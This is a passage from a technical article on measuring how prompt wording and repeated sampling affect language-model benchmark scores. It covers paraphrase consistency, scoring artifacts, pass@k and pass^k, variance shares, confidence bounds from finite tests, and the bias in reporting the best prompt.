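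An average can stay the same while results on individual questions change, because gains and losses cancel. Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and also 16.9% when each question was scored by the majority result over all its wordings. But a third of the questions it got right in the original wording, or 5.7% of all questions, were no longer correct under majority scoring, while another 5.7% became correct.

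However, a model can give conflicting results on a question without ever being right. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47.2% of SimpleQA questions, but its any-paraphrase accuracy was 2.4% and its all-paraphrase accuracy 0.3%. So it was right on some paraphrases and not others for only about 2% of the questions. On most of the other questions with conflicting results, it answered some paraphrases incorrectly and didn't attempt the rest.

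Faulty paraphrases may also explain part of the results, especially on GSM8K, where human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks in 7.6% of cases. If every disagreement involved a paraphrase that changed the problem, and these were spread at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one. A single faulty paraphrase can make a problem count as a failure for all-paraphrase accuracy, but it has little effect on the majority result. Every model's average on GSM8K fell by 3 to 7 points, while the majority results usually fell by less than 2.5 points, roughly as expected if some of the paraphrases were faulty.

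Faghih and colleagues repeated the test with stricter checks and found a similar pattern. The share of problems on which a model's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 but stayed around 18% for Qwen-3 0.6B. It is therefore hard to attribute the weaker models' instability to the paraphrases, but the size of the effect is less certain for the stronger models.

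### Does one success show latent knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues treat any-paraphrase accuracy as an estimate of *latent knowledge*, meaning what the model has learned but doesn't reliably produce. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model writes its answer freely. Even a model that had learned only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of cities to choose from.

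This works if the model is choosing among thousands of answers. With a 1 in 1,000 chance for each wording, nine independent wordings would produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time. But even when a model can't identify the correct answer, it can often narrow down the candidates. A model might have ten plausible candidates for every question and pick one by a fixed rule that depends on the exact characters of the prompt. Its decoding is deterministic, since the same prompt always gets the same answer, but each new wording has the same effect as a new random draw. Its any-paraphrase accuracy would be about 61% with nine wordings and over 99% with fifty, and its all-paraphrase accuracy would be practically zero.

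Real models are more consistent than that, so lucky guesses should be rarer. They are probably most common on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions and often leaves only two plausible answers, the myth and its denial. For 45% of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the original wording, at least one paraphrase led to a correct answer, compared with 20% on SimpleQA. A correct solution to a long maths problem is much harder to guess, so a single success on MATH-500 is better evidence of ability.

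Any-paraphrase accuracy also depends on the number of wordings tested, since adding wordings can only raise it. It is therefore a lower bound on the share of questions the model would answer correctly under some wording, although Faghih and colleagues describe it as approximating an upper bound on latent knowledge. As a measure of knowledge, it could be too high or too low, depending on whether lucky guesses outnumber the known answers that no tested wording elicited.

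A better test would count how often each answer appears. If a model has stored the right answer but retrieves it unreliably, that answer should usually appear more often than any particular wrong one. The majority results for factual questions can't show whether this happens because they count all wrong answers together.

Faghih and colleagues told seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six gave more correct answers. But while GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It attempted far more questions, and the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Its gain in correct answers looks more like the result of more guessing than of better access to knowledge. For GPT-4.1, the share of attempts that were correct rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

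### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A low score for a template can also mean that the scoring software failed to recognise correct answers. This may have happened in the rhyming task, where text-davinci-002 scored 8% with one template, although guessing between the two words would have scored about 50%. Either the model consistently preferred the word that didn't rhyme, or it often replied in a form that the software didn't accept.

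Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates. They compared traditional scoring with a judge, a language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and labels the response right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and ignores its response. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge's scores also ranked four open models in nearly the same order under every template, while traditional scores did not. On the MATH benchmark, where the traditional software already recognised equivalent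 expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. This is convincing for each template's accuracy, but the results for individual questions were less stable. For each benchmark, they had people check one model's answers to 50 questions. The models answered 27% of these questions correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others, so any-paraphrase accuracy was 27 points higher than all-paraphrase accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gap was 48 points. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy hardly changed, the verdict changed on 14% of the questions.

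Hua and Faghih disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that rewording the prompt changes many individual answers but has little effect on accuracy when the scoring is sound. Hua and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the best and worst templates have similar scores, but not their further claim that templates have minimal effect on whether an answer is correct. The multiple-choice results should not count as evidence of latent knowledge, since someone guessing among four options separately for each of 12 templates would be right at least once 97% of the time.

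*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) found an even clearer scoring error. The audit tested small open models on several benchmarks with five kinds of prompt, and marked multiple-choice answers by their first character. On ARC-Challenge, asking for step-by-step reasoning appeared to cut the average accuracy of five models from 79.6% to 14.2%, because the responses began with words like "Let" or "Looking" and the software marked them wrong. When the software searched the same responses for phrases such as "final answer" instead, accuracy was 75.5%. When the models had to end their step-by-step reasoning with a single letter, accuracy was 80.8%.

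Karmakar and Chatterjee also report gaps between the other four kinds of prompt, from 5 points for Phi-4-mini to 57 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These gaps don't show that the models are sensitive to the prompt, because the software still looked only at the first character. DeepSeek-R1 is especially likely to be affected by the same error because it learned to reason before it answers.

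Other work from 2026 measures sensitivity inside the models, where answer matching can't affect the results. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template usually influenced the model's scores for possible next tokens more than the question did. Some of that influence may only determine how the answer begins, as in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models and reports that an internal measure of sensitivity agreed well with the consistency of their outputs. At least some of the sensitivity therefore seems to be real.

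Judges are also prompted, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes sensitivity to the judge's prompt from sensitivity to the model's prompt. A change in the error rate is evidence about the measurement if it comes from changing the judge's prompt, and about the model if it comes from changing the model's prompt. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts for comparing four models, and the ranking changed under 36 of them. That judge had to decide which response was better, which is harder than checking a response against a known answer. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges on ARC-Challenge.

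### Which prompts count

Best-case and worst-case scores depend only on which prompts are on the list. Adding a template can raise the best-template score and any-paraphrase accuracy, or lower the worst-template score and all-paraphrase accuracy, but it can't do the opposite. Averages and quantiles also depend on how much weight each prompt gets.

The weights given to prompts can greatly change the average, as Mizrahi and colleagues' results for Falcon-Instruct-7B show. The model scored 81% when asked for a word that does not "contain" a given letter, and 19% when "have" replaced "contain". With equal weights, the average is 50%. If nine users in ten wrote "contain", the average would be 75%, and if nine in ten wrote "have", it would be 25%. The claim "Most prompts work on most items" would be true for the first group of users and false for the second, but the best and worst scores would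 be 81% and 19% for both.

Testers usually get their prompts from a language model and weight them equally, so the population reflects the kinds of prompts that model tends to write. Some of the prompts will be faulty. Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% of the generated templates on one benchmark and 16% on another, but found that leaving them in hardly changed the models' rankings by average or maximum score. They concluded that nobody needs to check the templates by hand. That may be right for those two scores, but it would be bad advice for all-paraphrase accuracy.

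Filtering changes the population too. Faghih and colleagues removed paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original, but real users often type nearly identical questions. If many people ask "What is 48 + 76?" in almost the same words, two random users may be less likely to get conflicting answers than two random paraphrases. This could offset the reason Faghih and colleagues give for calling their estimates of instability conservative, which is that real users vary their phrasing more than the carefully checked paraphrases do.

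Cao and colleagues argue for testing real user requests, which often don't separate into a general instruction and a particular input. Their original requests are closer to what users write than their paraphrases, which GPT-4 wrote. To find out whether a model succeeds on most of the prompts it will receive, a tester would ideally collect the wordings different people use for the same request and weight each by how often it occurs.

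The relevant population of prompts is different for a skilled user. Polo and colleagues' 95% quantile describes a template that beats most of the others on a given list, but an expert writes their own prompts. They might ask for reasoning first, or add worked examples, which greatly improved GPT-3's performance on two-digit sums. If the list contains only rewordings of a bare question, even the best template's score may underestimate what an expert could get. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the set of prompts remains an open question.

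## Varying prompts and samples together

Repeated samples from one prompt give no information about other wordings, and a single sample from each of many wordings gives very little information about any one of them. A test needs both multiple prompts and repeated samples to distinguish model A, which succeeds with probability 0.95 on one of ten prompts and never on the other nine, from model B, which succeeds with probability 0.10 on all ten. Running each prompt once will produce about one success from either model. Drawing 20 samples from one randomly chosen prompt will usually produce no successes from A and about two from B. With 20 samples from every prompt, A will produce about 19 successes, all from the same prompt, and B will produce about 20, spread over most of its prompts.

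In a *crossed design*, the tester combines every prompt with every item and draws several samples from each combination. This gives a separate estimate of the success rate for each prompt, and the readings about prompts and samples depend on these estimates.

In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) drew repeated samples from many versions of a task, using OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each model, they took one programming problem and one cybersecurity exercise that it sometimes solved. The model wrote 30 versions of each, and the researchers drew 50 solutions per version. The versions could differ a lot on the surface. For example, a programming problem about tiling a royal causeway became one about painting an interstellar vessel.

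Even if every version had the same success rate, the 30 observed rates would differ by chance. At a true rate of 0.5, their standard deviation would be about 0.07. The observed rates varied more than chance would explain in all four experiments, with p-values below 0.0005, so the wording affected the success rate. In another test with 25 versions of one problem, a one-sentence hint raised the average success rate from 60% to 68%, but some versions without the hint did better than some with it.

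*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a pattern closer to model A's, in a task where models chose genes from experimental data. Individual prompts could give highly stable outputs over repeated runs, but two similar prompts led to different choices. Those prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following different instructions.

Measuring the two kinds of variation separately is not enough. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a test that runs one wording with ten seeds, then 30 wordings at temperature zero. Such a test can show that one wording gives stable answers and that answers differ between wordings, but not whether the other 29 wordings give stable answers too.

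### Three ways to spend k attempts

Suppose a tester has k attempts at an item and no idea which prompt is best. The tester could pick one prompt at random and sample it k times, pick a fresh random prompt for every attempt, with repeats allowed, or use k different prompts once each. For ten attempts with independent samples, the results are:

| Ten attempts | A: at least one success | B: at least one success | A: all succeed | B: all succeed |
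|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, ten samples | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A fresh random prompt each time | 0.63 | 0.65 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten different prompts, once each | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The choice doesn't affect B, because its prompts are equally good. For A, it changes the chance of at least one success from 0.10 to 0.95. B looks far better when the tester keeps to one prompt, the two models are nearly level when the tester uses fresh prompts, and A is well ahead when the tester uses every prompt.

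The order is the same for every model. Moving down the table, the chance of at least one success can only rise or stay the same, and the chance that all attempts succeed can only fall or stay the same. To prove this, let q = 1 − p be the failure rate of a prompt and q̄ the average failure rate over m prompts, with k no larger than m. The chance that all k attempts fail is

- the average of qᵏ over the prompts, with one random prompt;
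- q̄ᵏ, with a fresh random prompt each time;
- the average, over all sets of k prompts, of the product of their failure rates, with k different prompts.

The average of qᵏ is at least q̄ᵏ because the curve qᵏ bends upwards and so never goes below its tangent at q̄:

qᵏ ≥ q̄ᵏ + k q̄ᵏ⁻¹(q − q̄).

Averaging over the prompts removes the last term, since the differences from an average cancel.

It remains to show that the average product is at most q̄ᵏ. If all failure rates are equal, every product is exactly q̄ᵏ. Otherwise, some prompt has a rate a below q̄ and another has a rate b above it. Replace a with q̄ and b with a + b − q̄, which keeps the overall average the same. For k of at least 2, this affects the products as follows:

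- A product containing both rates can't get smaller, because q̄(a + b − q̄) − ab = (q̄ − a)(b − q̄), which is positive.
- Products containing only one of the two rates come in pairs that are otherwise identical. Their sum depends only on a + b, so it stays the same.
- Products containing neither rate stay the same.

Each replacement sets at least one more prompt's rate to q̄, so after at most m − 1 replacements all the rates equal q̄ and the average product is q̄ᵏ. No replacement lowered the average product, so it was at most q̄ᵏ at the start. The same argument with success rates in place of failure rates gives the result for k successes in a row.

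If V is the variance of the success rates between prompts, the chance that two attempts both fail is q̄² + V when they share one random prompt, q̄² when each draws its prompt independently, and q̄² − V/(m − 1) when the two prompts must differ. The last two differ by only V/(m − 1), so with thousands of prompts it hardly matters whether a prompt can come up twice. It matters for A because ten attempts without repeats use up the list and are certain to include the good prompt.

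The proof assumes that the tester chooses prompts at random. A tester who already knows A's good prompt should use it every time. At least one success in ten tries is then almost certain, and ten successes in a row are 60% likely.

A paper that reports success in "k trials" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the wording changed between trials. If each trial uses a new prompt, the result for each item depends only on the average success rate across prompts, so it can't show how many of the prompts work.

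### Trials with a simulated user

Pass^k has had this complication since Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which GPT-4 plays the customer. GPT-4 receives the same hidden instructions in every trial of a task, such as which items to return and how to behave, but writes new messages each time. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 for the customer and to zero for the model being tested. Most of the variation between trials therefore presumably starts with the customer's wording, although temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies.

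So a pass^8 below 25% means that GPT-4o rarely succeeds in all eight of eight fresh conversations about the same request, not that it rarely gives eight good replies in a row to one fixed prompt. This is much closer to using a fresh prompt for each attempt. Yao and colleagues wanted to measure this because real customers phrase the same request differently.

The comparison isn't exact because the customer responds to the model. A confusing question from the model may lead to a confusing answer, so the model partly determines its own later prompts. The customer's wording also varies only as much as GPT-4 varies it when following one instruction. The customer can also cause a failure. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed.

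To separate the two sources of variation, a tester could save several customers' opening messages and run the model several times from each. This would show whether the model fails occasionally on all of them or consistently on certain ones.

### Rephrasing between attempts

If different prompts have different success rates, rephrasing between attempts should raise pass@k. Dalal and colleagues tested this on 60 competition-level programming problems by comparing repeated sampling of the original problem with rewriting the problem for every attempt. They calculated pass@k for the rewriting method from the average success rate over 25 rewritten versions, which corresponds to drawing a new random version for each attempt.

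Published problems may appear in a model's training data in their original wording. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a rewritten version in place of each original, choosing the one with the median success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

| Starting wording | Method | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Same wording | 29.8% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
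| Published | Rephrased each time | 26.5% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Rewritten | Same wording | 26.2% | 40.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten | Rephrased each time | 26.5% | 44.7% | 48.2% |

Rephrasing the published problems lowered the score by about three points for a single attempt but raised it slightly for 20 attempts (k = 20). With the rewritten starting point, the gain at k = 20 was more than five points. For o3-mini, the corresponding gains were 0.9 and 2.0 points.

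The larger gains are probably overestimates. For the rewritten problems, Dalal and colleagues scored the repeated wording from only 20 samples per problem, using the plug-in estimate of pass@k, which is too low on average. For a problem with a success rate of 0.02, the true pass@20 is 0.33, but the estimate averages 0.23. The score for rephrasing used 480 samples per problem, so it is much less biased. Choosing the median version also favours rephrasing on hard problems, because if most versions never work and a few sometimes do, the median version never works.

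*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on the 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex. The best of three rephrasing methods raised pass@10 by 6.5% to 13.7% for four models. These are relative gains, so a rise from 80% to 88% would count as 10%. They are also somewhat inflated because the best method was picked after the results were known.

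They also prove that varying the prompt lowers the chance that every attempt fails, provided the variations change the success rate and none does much worse than the original prompt. This fits their experiments with text added to the question. Unrelated text, such as ideas for baking recipes, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word. Relevant ideas for solving the problem helped most, more than rephrasings did. But an idea can also act as a hint, which raises the average success rate as well as the variation between prompts. A gain from adding ideas is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of wording than a gain from rephrasing.

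Varying the prompts brought no consistent gain when the most frequent answer had to be correct. Majority voting favors the answer with the highest average probability over the prompts, so a few prompts that work very well may not be enough.

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to respond differently to prefixes such as "Strategy 1" and "Strategy 2", then sampled one answer with each of k different prefixes. On school maths problems, pass@k rose by about 3% on average for two models without a loss at k = 1, but it fell for a third model. The paper's theory assumes that the prefixes together produce the same distribution of answers as the original model. The average success rate then stays the same, so pass@k can improve only if the prefixes differ in their success rates, not just in the kinds of solution they produce.

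### Item, prompt and sample variance

The amount by which success rates differ between prompts can be expressed as a share of the total variance in outcomes. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With one fixed prompt per question, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to random sampling. When each item has several prompts, there are three parts:

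total variance = variance of the items' average success rates + average variance of p between prompts for the same item + average of p(1 − p).

The last part is the sampling variance, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a single outcome with success rate p. Suppose a model has these success rates on two sums:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

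The overall average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each sum's average is 0.3 from the overall average, so the item variance is 0.3² = 0.09. Each prompt's average is 0.2 from its sum's average, so the prompt variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The sampling variance is the average of 0, 0.24, 0.24 and 0, which is 0.12. The item accounts for 36% of the total, the prompt for 16% and sampling for 48%.

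These shares would be the same if the two success rates for Sum 2 were swapped. Template 1 is better for both sums in the table, but after the swap Template 2 would be better for Sum 2, and the templates would have equal averages. The prompt variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a user needs one good template or a different wording for each item.

The prompt variance also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. It is zero for a model with a success rate of 0.1 on every prompt and for a model with a rate of 0.9 on every prompt. But it distinguishes model A from model B. It is 0.081 for A, which is 94% of A's total variance of 0.086, and zero for B.

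For a single item, this share is also the correlation between two samples from the same randomly chosen prompt. Shah and colleagues give a rough rule for the effective number of attempts when outcomes have correlation ρ:

effective attempts ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Ten samples from one random prompt are then equivalent to about 1.05 independent attempts for A and ten for B. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which A's chance of success barely rose between one sample and ten.

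### One sample per prompt

A tester who draws only one sample from each prompt can't separate prompt variance from sampling variance. For the two sums above, the tester can estimate only their total, 0.16. If the tester attributes all of it to the prompt, the prompt's share appears to be 64% instead of 16%.

If a tester runs each of Model B's ten prompts once, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds while others fail. The tester would probably conclude that some wordings work and others don't, even though the wording makes no difference.

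Deterministic decoding prevents this confusion but changes what the test measures. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.55 under one prompt and 0.45 under another, and there is only one wrong answer. With random sampling, the prompt accounts for 1% of the variance in correctness. With greedy decoding, the first prompt always succeeds and the second always fails, so the prompt accounts for all of it. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

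### Estimates of the prompt's share

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They drew 100 samples from each model with each of ten prompts, so they could estimate the sampling variance separately:

| Share of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
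| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remainder for originality came from combinations of model and prompt, because different models did best with different prompts. The same prompts had a large effect on one measure and very little on the other, so a model's sensitivity to prompts depends on what is being measured. Some prompts gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid obvious ideas, so the 36.4% includes the effect of changing what was asked for as well as how it was worded.

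Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed benchmark questions in ways meant to keep the correct answer the same. They added typos, quotation marks, blank lines and personas, split and merged words, and paraphrased. They estimate that these changes account for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each version of each question only once, so the prompt's share includes any variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound. The bound should be close to the true share if the model's outputs are nearly deterministic, which is harder to ensure for commercial models.

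The estimate also depends on the mix of prompt changes tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging change to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points over six benchmarks, while the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4 points. By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. If the test had used only careful rewordings, the prompt's share would probably have been much smaller.

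Messing's figures for MMLU, the collection of exam questions, seem to contradict this. Four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, while *Brittlebench* puts its share on MMLU at over half. Messing used milder changes, but the two percentages also measure different things. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of individual outcomes, and Messing divides up the variance of the final average score. With N items, V templates and R samples from each combination, and leaving aside differences between models and temperatures, the latter is

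item variance/N + template variance/V + item–template variance/(NV) + sampling variance/(NVR).

Template variance comes from some templates being better overall, and item–template variance comes from different templates suiting different items. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and four templates, with one sample from each combination and the same variances as before. The prompt accounts for about 94% of the variance of the average score if one template tends to be better for every item, but only about 8% if different templates suit different items, as after the swap. In both cases, the prompt accounts for 16% of the variance in individual outcomes. *Brittlebench* and Messing could therefore both be right about MMLU if rewording changes many individual answers but hardly changes the average.

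Sampling variance can also go unrecognised in tests that include repeated runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% of the variance to repeats when comparing models and 1.2% when comparing reasoning strategies, and reports that about a quarter is unexplained. But its "repeat effects" seem to capture only whether one whole run went better than another. If a model gains some answers and loses as many others between two runs, the runs have the same average and the changes are counted as unexplained variance. Most of the variance that remains after accounting for each system's performance on each item should be this kind of sampling variation.

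### Reporting conventions and their readings

Reporting two separate scores can be more informative than reporting a single variance share. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency over repeated runs as the average of (2p − 1)² across items, where p is an item's success rate. This value is 1 if an item always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The paper measures prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1. A model that often fails can still score high on both. The robustness score can also miss changes in individual answers because it compares averages.

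The table below gives the values for models A and B on their single item. Rabanser and colleagues' scores for A depend on whether the original wording is the good prompt or one of the nine that never work, so the table gives both values in that order. "Random" means every prompt is equally likely.

| What the tester reports | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts and samples | Chance that a random prompt succeeds on one sample | 0.095 | 0.10 |
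| Success rate of the best prompt | Some prompt succeeds on this share of samples | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Success rate of the worst prompt | Every prompt succeeds on at least this share of samples | 0 | 0.10 |
| Share of prompts with p ≥ 0.5 | How many prompts succeed on at least half of their samples | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected share of prompts with a success in 20 samples | How many prompts succeed on some sample | 0.10 | 0.88 |
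| Pass@10, one random prompt | Chance that a random prompt succeeds on some sample out of ten | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Pass@10, fresh random prompts | Chance of a success in ten random prompt-and-sample pairs | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pass@10, ten different prompts | Chance that some prompt works in a given round | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Pass^10, one random prompt | Chance that a random prompt succeeds on all ten samples | 0.06 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
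| Pass^10, fresh random prompts | Chance that ten random prompt-and-sample pairs all succeed | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pass^10, ten different prompts | Chance that every prompt works in a given round | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Prompt's share of the variance | How much of the variation comes from the prompt, whatever the success rate | 94% | 0% |
| Consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues | Whether samples from the original wording agree, in success or failure | 0.81 or 1 | 0.64 |
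| Prompt robustness, from Rabanser and colleagues | Whether average accuracy survives rewording | 0 or undefined | 1 |

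## What a finite test can establish

The figures for models A and B depend on knowing their success rates. A tester has only a finite number of outputs, and what those outputs can prove or refute depends on the reading.

One correct answer proves that some prompt succeeds on some sample, even if the model was lucky, as long as the checking is sound. No number of failures refutes this claim, since the next prompt or sample might succeed. One failure does refute the claim that every prompt succeeds on every sample, but no number of successes proves it. The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false, and "all swans are white", which nobody can conclusively verify.

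Claims that mix the two quantifiers are out of reach in both directions:

| Reading | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt succeeds on some sample. | One success | No finite test |
| Every prompt succeeds on every sample. | No finite test | One failure |
| Some prompt succeeds on every sample. | No finite test | No finite test |
| Every prompt succeeds on some sample. | No finite test | No finite test |

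A failure refutes the third claim only for the prompt that failed, and a success proves the fourth only for the prompt that succeeded. The table assumes an unlimited supply of prompts and samples. If the claims cover only ten prompts, one success on each proves the fourth claim. If decoding is also truly deterministic, running each prompt once settles all four claims.

A finite test can give strong evidence that a prompt succeeds on most samples, but it can't prove it. A prompt with a success rate of 0.5 can succeed 20 times in a row, but this would happen in only about one in a million tests of 20 samples, so 20 straight successes are very strong evidence that the rate is higher.

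### Bounds on a success rate

If the samples are independent, all 20 succeed with probability p²⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.861, and it is lower for any smaller p. A tester who sees 20 successes in 20 runs can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 0.86. If none of n samples succeeds, the same reasoning gives an upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs, this is 0.0099, or about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

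| Runs | If all succeed, p is at least | If none succeeds, p is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.259 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. To get the bound below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms.

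Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem when a trial shows no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with stressing that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. When *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of confidence interval to a setting that had produced no harmful outputs, the lower bound was zero, so the test didn't show that there was any risk either.

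The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of such tests give a wrong bound. The probability that p is at least 0.86 after this particular test is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand. *Don't Pass@k* (2026) recommends calculating that probability instead of reporting pass@k. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, 20 successes in 20 runs give a 95% probability that p is at least 0.867, so the two methods nearly agree here.

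The bounds also hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until 20 successes appear in a row will eventually get them from almost any model. At a success rate of 0.8, this takes about 430 runs on average.

### Bounds for a population of prompts

The same arithmetic applies to prompts if the tester draws them at random from a stated population. With deterministic decoding, 20 successes from 20 randomly drawn prompts support the claim that the model succeeds on at least 86% of the population. If outputs are sampled, with one sample per prompt, the same result supports only the claim that the average success rate is at least 0.86. An average that high requires at least 72% of the prompts to have a success rate of 0.5 or more.

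Suppose the tester can afford 400 runs and all of them succeed. There are two obvious ways to have spent them:

- With 20 random prompts and 20 samples each, at least 85% of the prompts have a success rate of 0.86 or more. This is slightly below 86% because a worse prompt can still pass all 20 runs up to 5% of the time.
- With 400 random prompts and one sample each, the average success rate is at least 0.992, so at least 94% of the prompts have a success rate of 0.86 or more.

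Using more prompts is better when no runs fail. Once some do, the tester needs repeated samples to separate the prompt's effect from chance.

Prompts from a common source may not be independent draws. Suppose a language model writes five paraphrases of each of four original wordings, and paraphrases of the same original always succeed or fail together. Twenty successes are then only as much evidence as four independent ones, and the lower bound falls from 0.86 to 0.47. *Two Conformal Constructions* gives the prompts' shared origin as one reason its bound might not hold.

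The result applies only to the population the prompts came from, however many the tester draws. Random draws are also a poor way to rule out a rare good prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, 300 random prompts will miss it 74% of the time. The claim "some prompt succeeds on most samples" would then be true, even though the tester correctly concluded that the average success rate was below 1%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent.

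### The best prompt usually looks better than it is

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts, draws 20 samples from each, and reports the highest success rate. If every prompt's true success rate is 0.5, the reported rate will average 0.67, and in 45% of such tests the best prompt will succeed at least 14 times out of 20. Each prompt's observed rate is right on average, but picking the highest one favors prompts that got lucky, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. The reported rate would average 0.77 with 100 equally good prompts and 20 samples each, and 0.55 with ten prompts and 200 samples each.

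The remedy is to draw fresh samples from the chosen prompt and report only those. They will succeed half the time on average, because the earlier luck doesn't carry over. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of several answers using a judge whose scores vary. The highest score can rise with the number of answers even if all the answers are equally good, and scoring the winner afresh removes the bias.

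A tester who can't draw more samples can use a stricter bound. If one of ten prompts succeeded in all 20 runs, its success rate is at least 0.77 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.86 if it had been the only prompt tested. The lower figure comes from dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the ten prompts.

A tester who chooses a template for a whole benchmark needs fresh items to test it on, not just fresh samples. The template may happen to suit the particular items in the test, and with deterministic decoding a second run on them would give the same outputs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also advises researchers who use models to label texts to use fresh items. Choosing a prompt on labelled examples makes its score on them too high, even though trying out prompts doesn't train the model and so can't make it memorise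 them.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on maths and law questions with 11 open models. Automatic searches produced a shortlist of prompts for each model, and the best prompt's score exceeded a reference score by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. This gap probably overstates the bias. The reference score was an average over the whole shortlist, with only slightly more weight on better prompts, so the gap includes any real advantage of the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the reporting rules contribute to the gap.

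They also chose the best prompt on a random half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over repeated splits. The best prompt's score on all the questions was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. Part of that gap may be a small real difference in prompt quality, since choosing a prompt using half the questions is less reliable.

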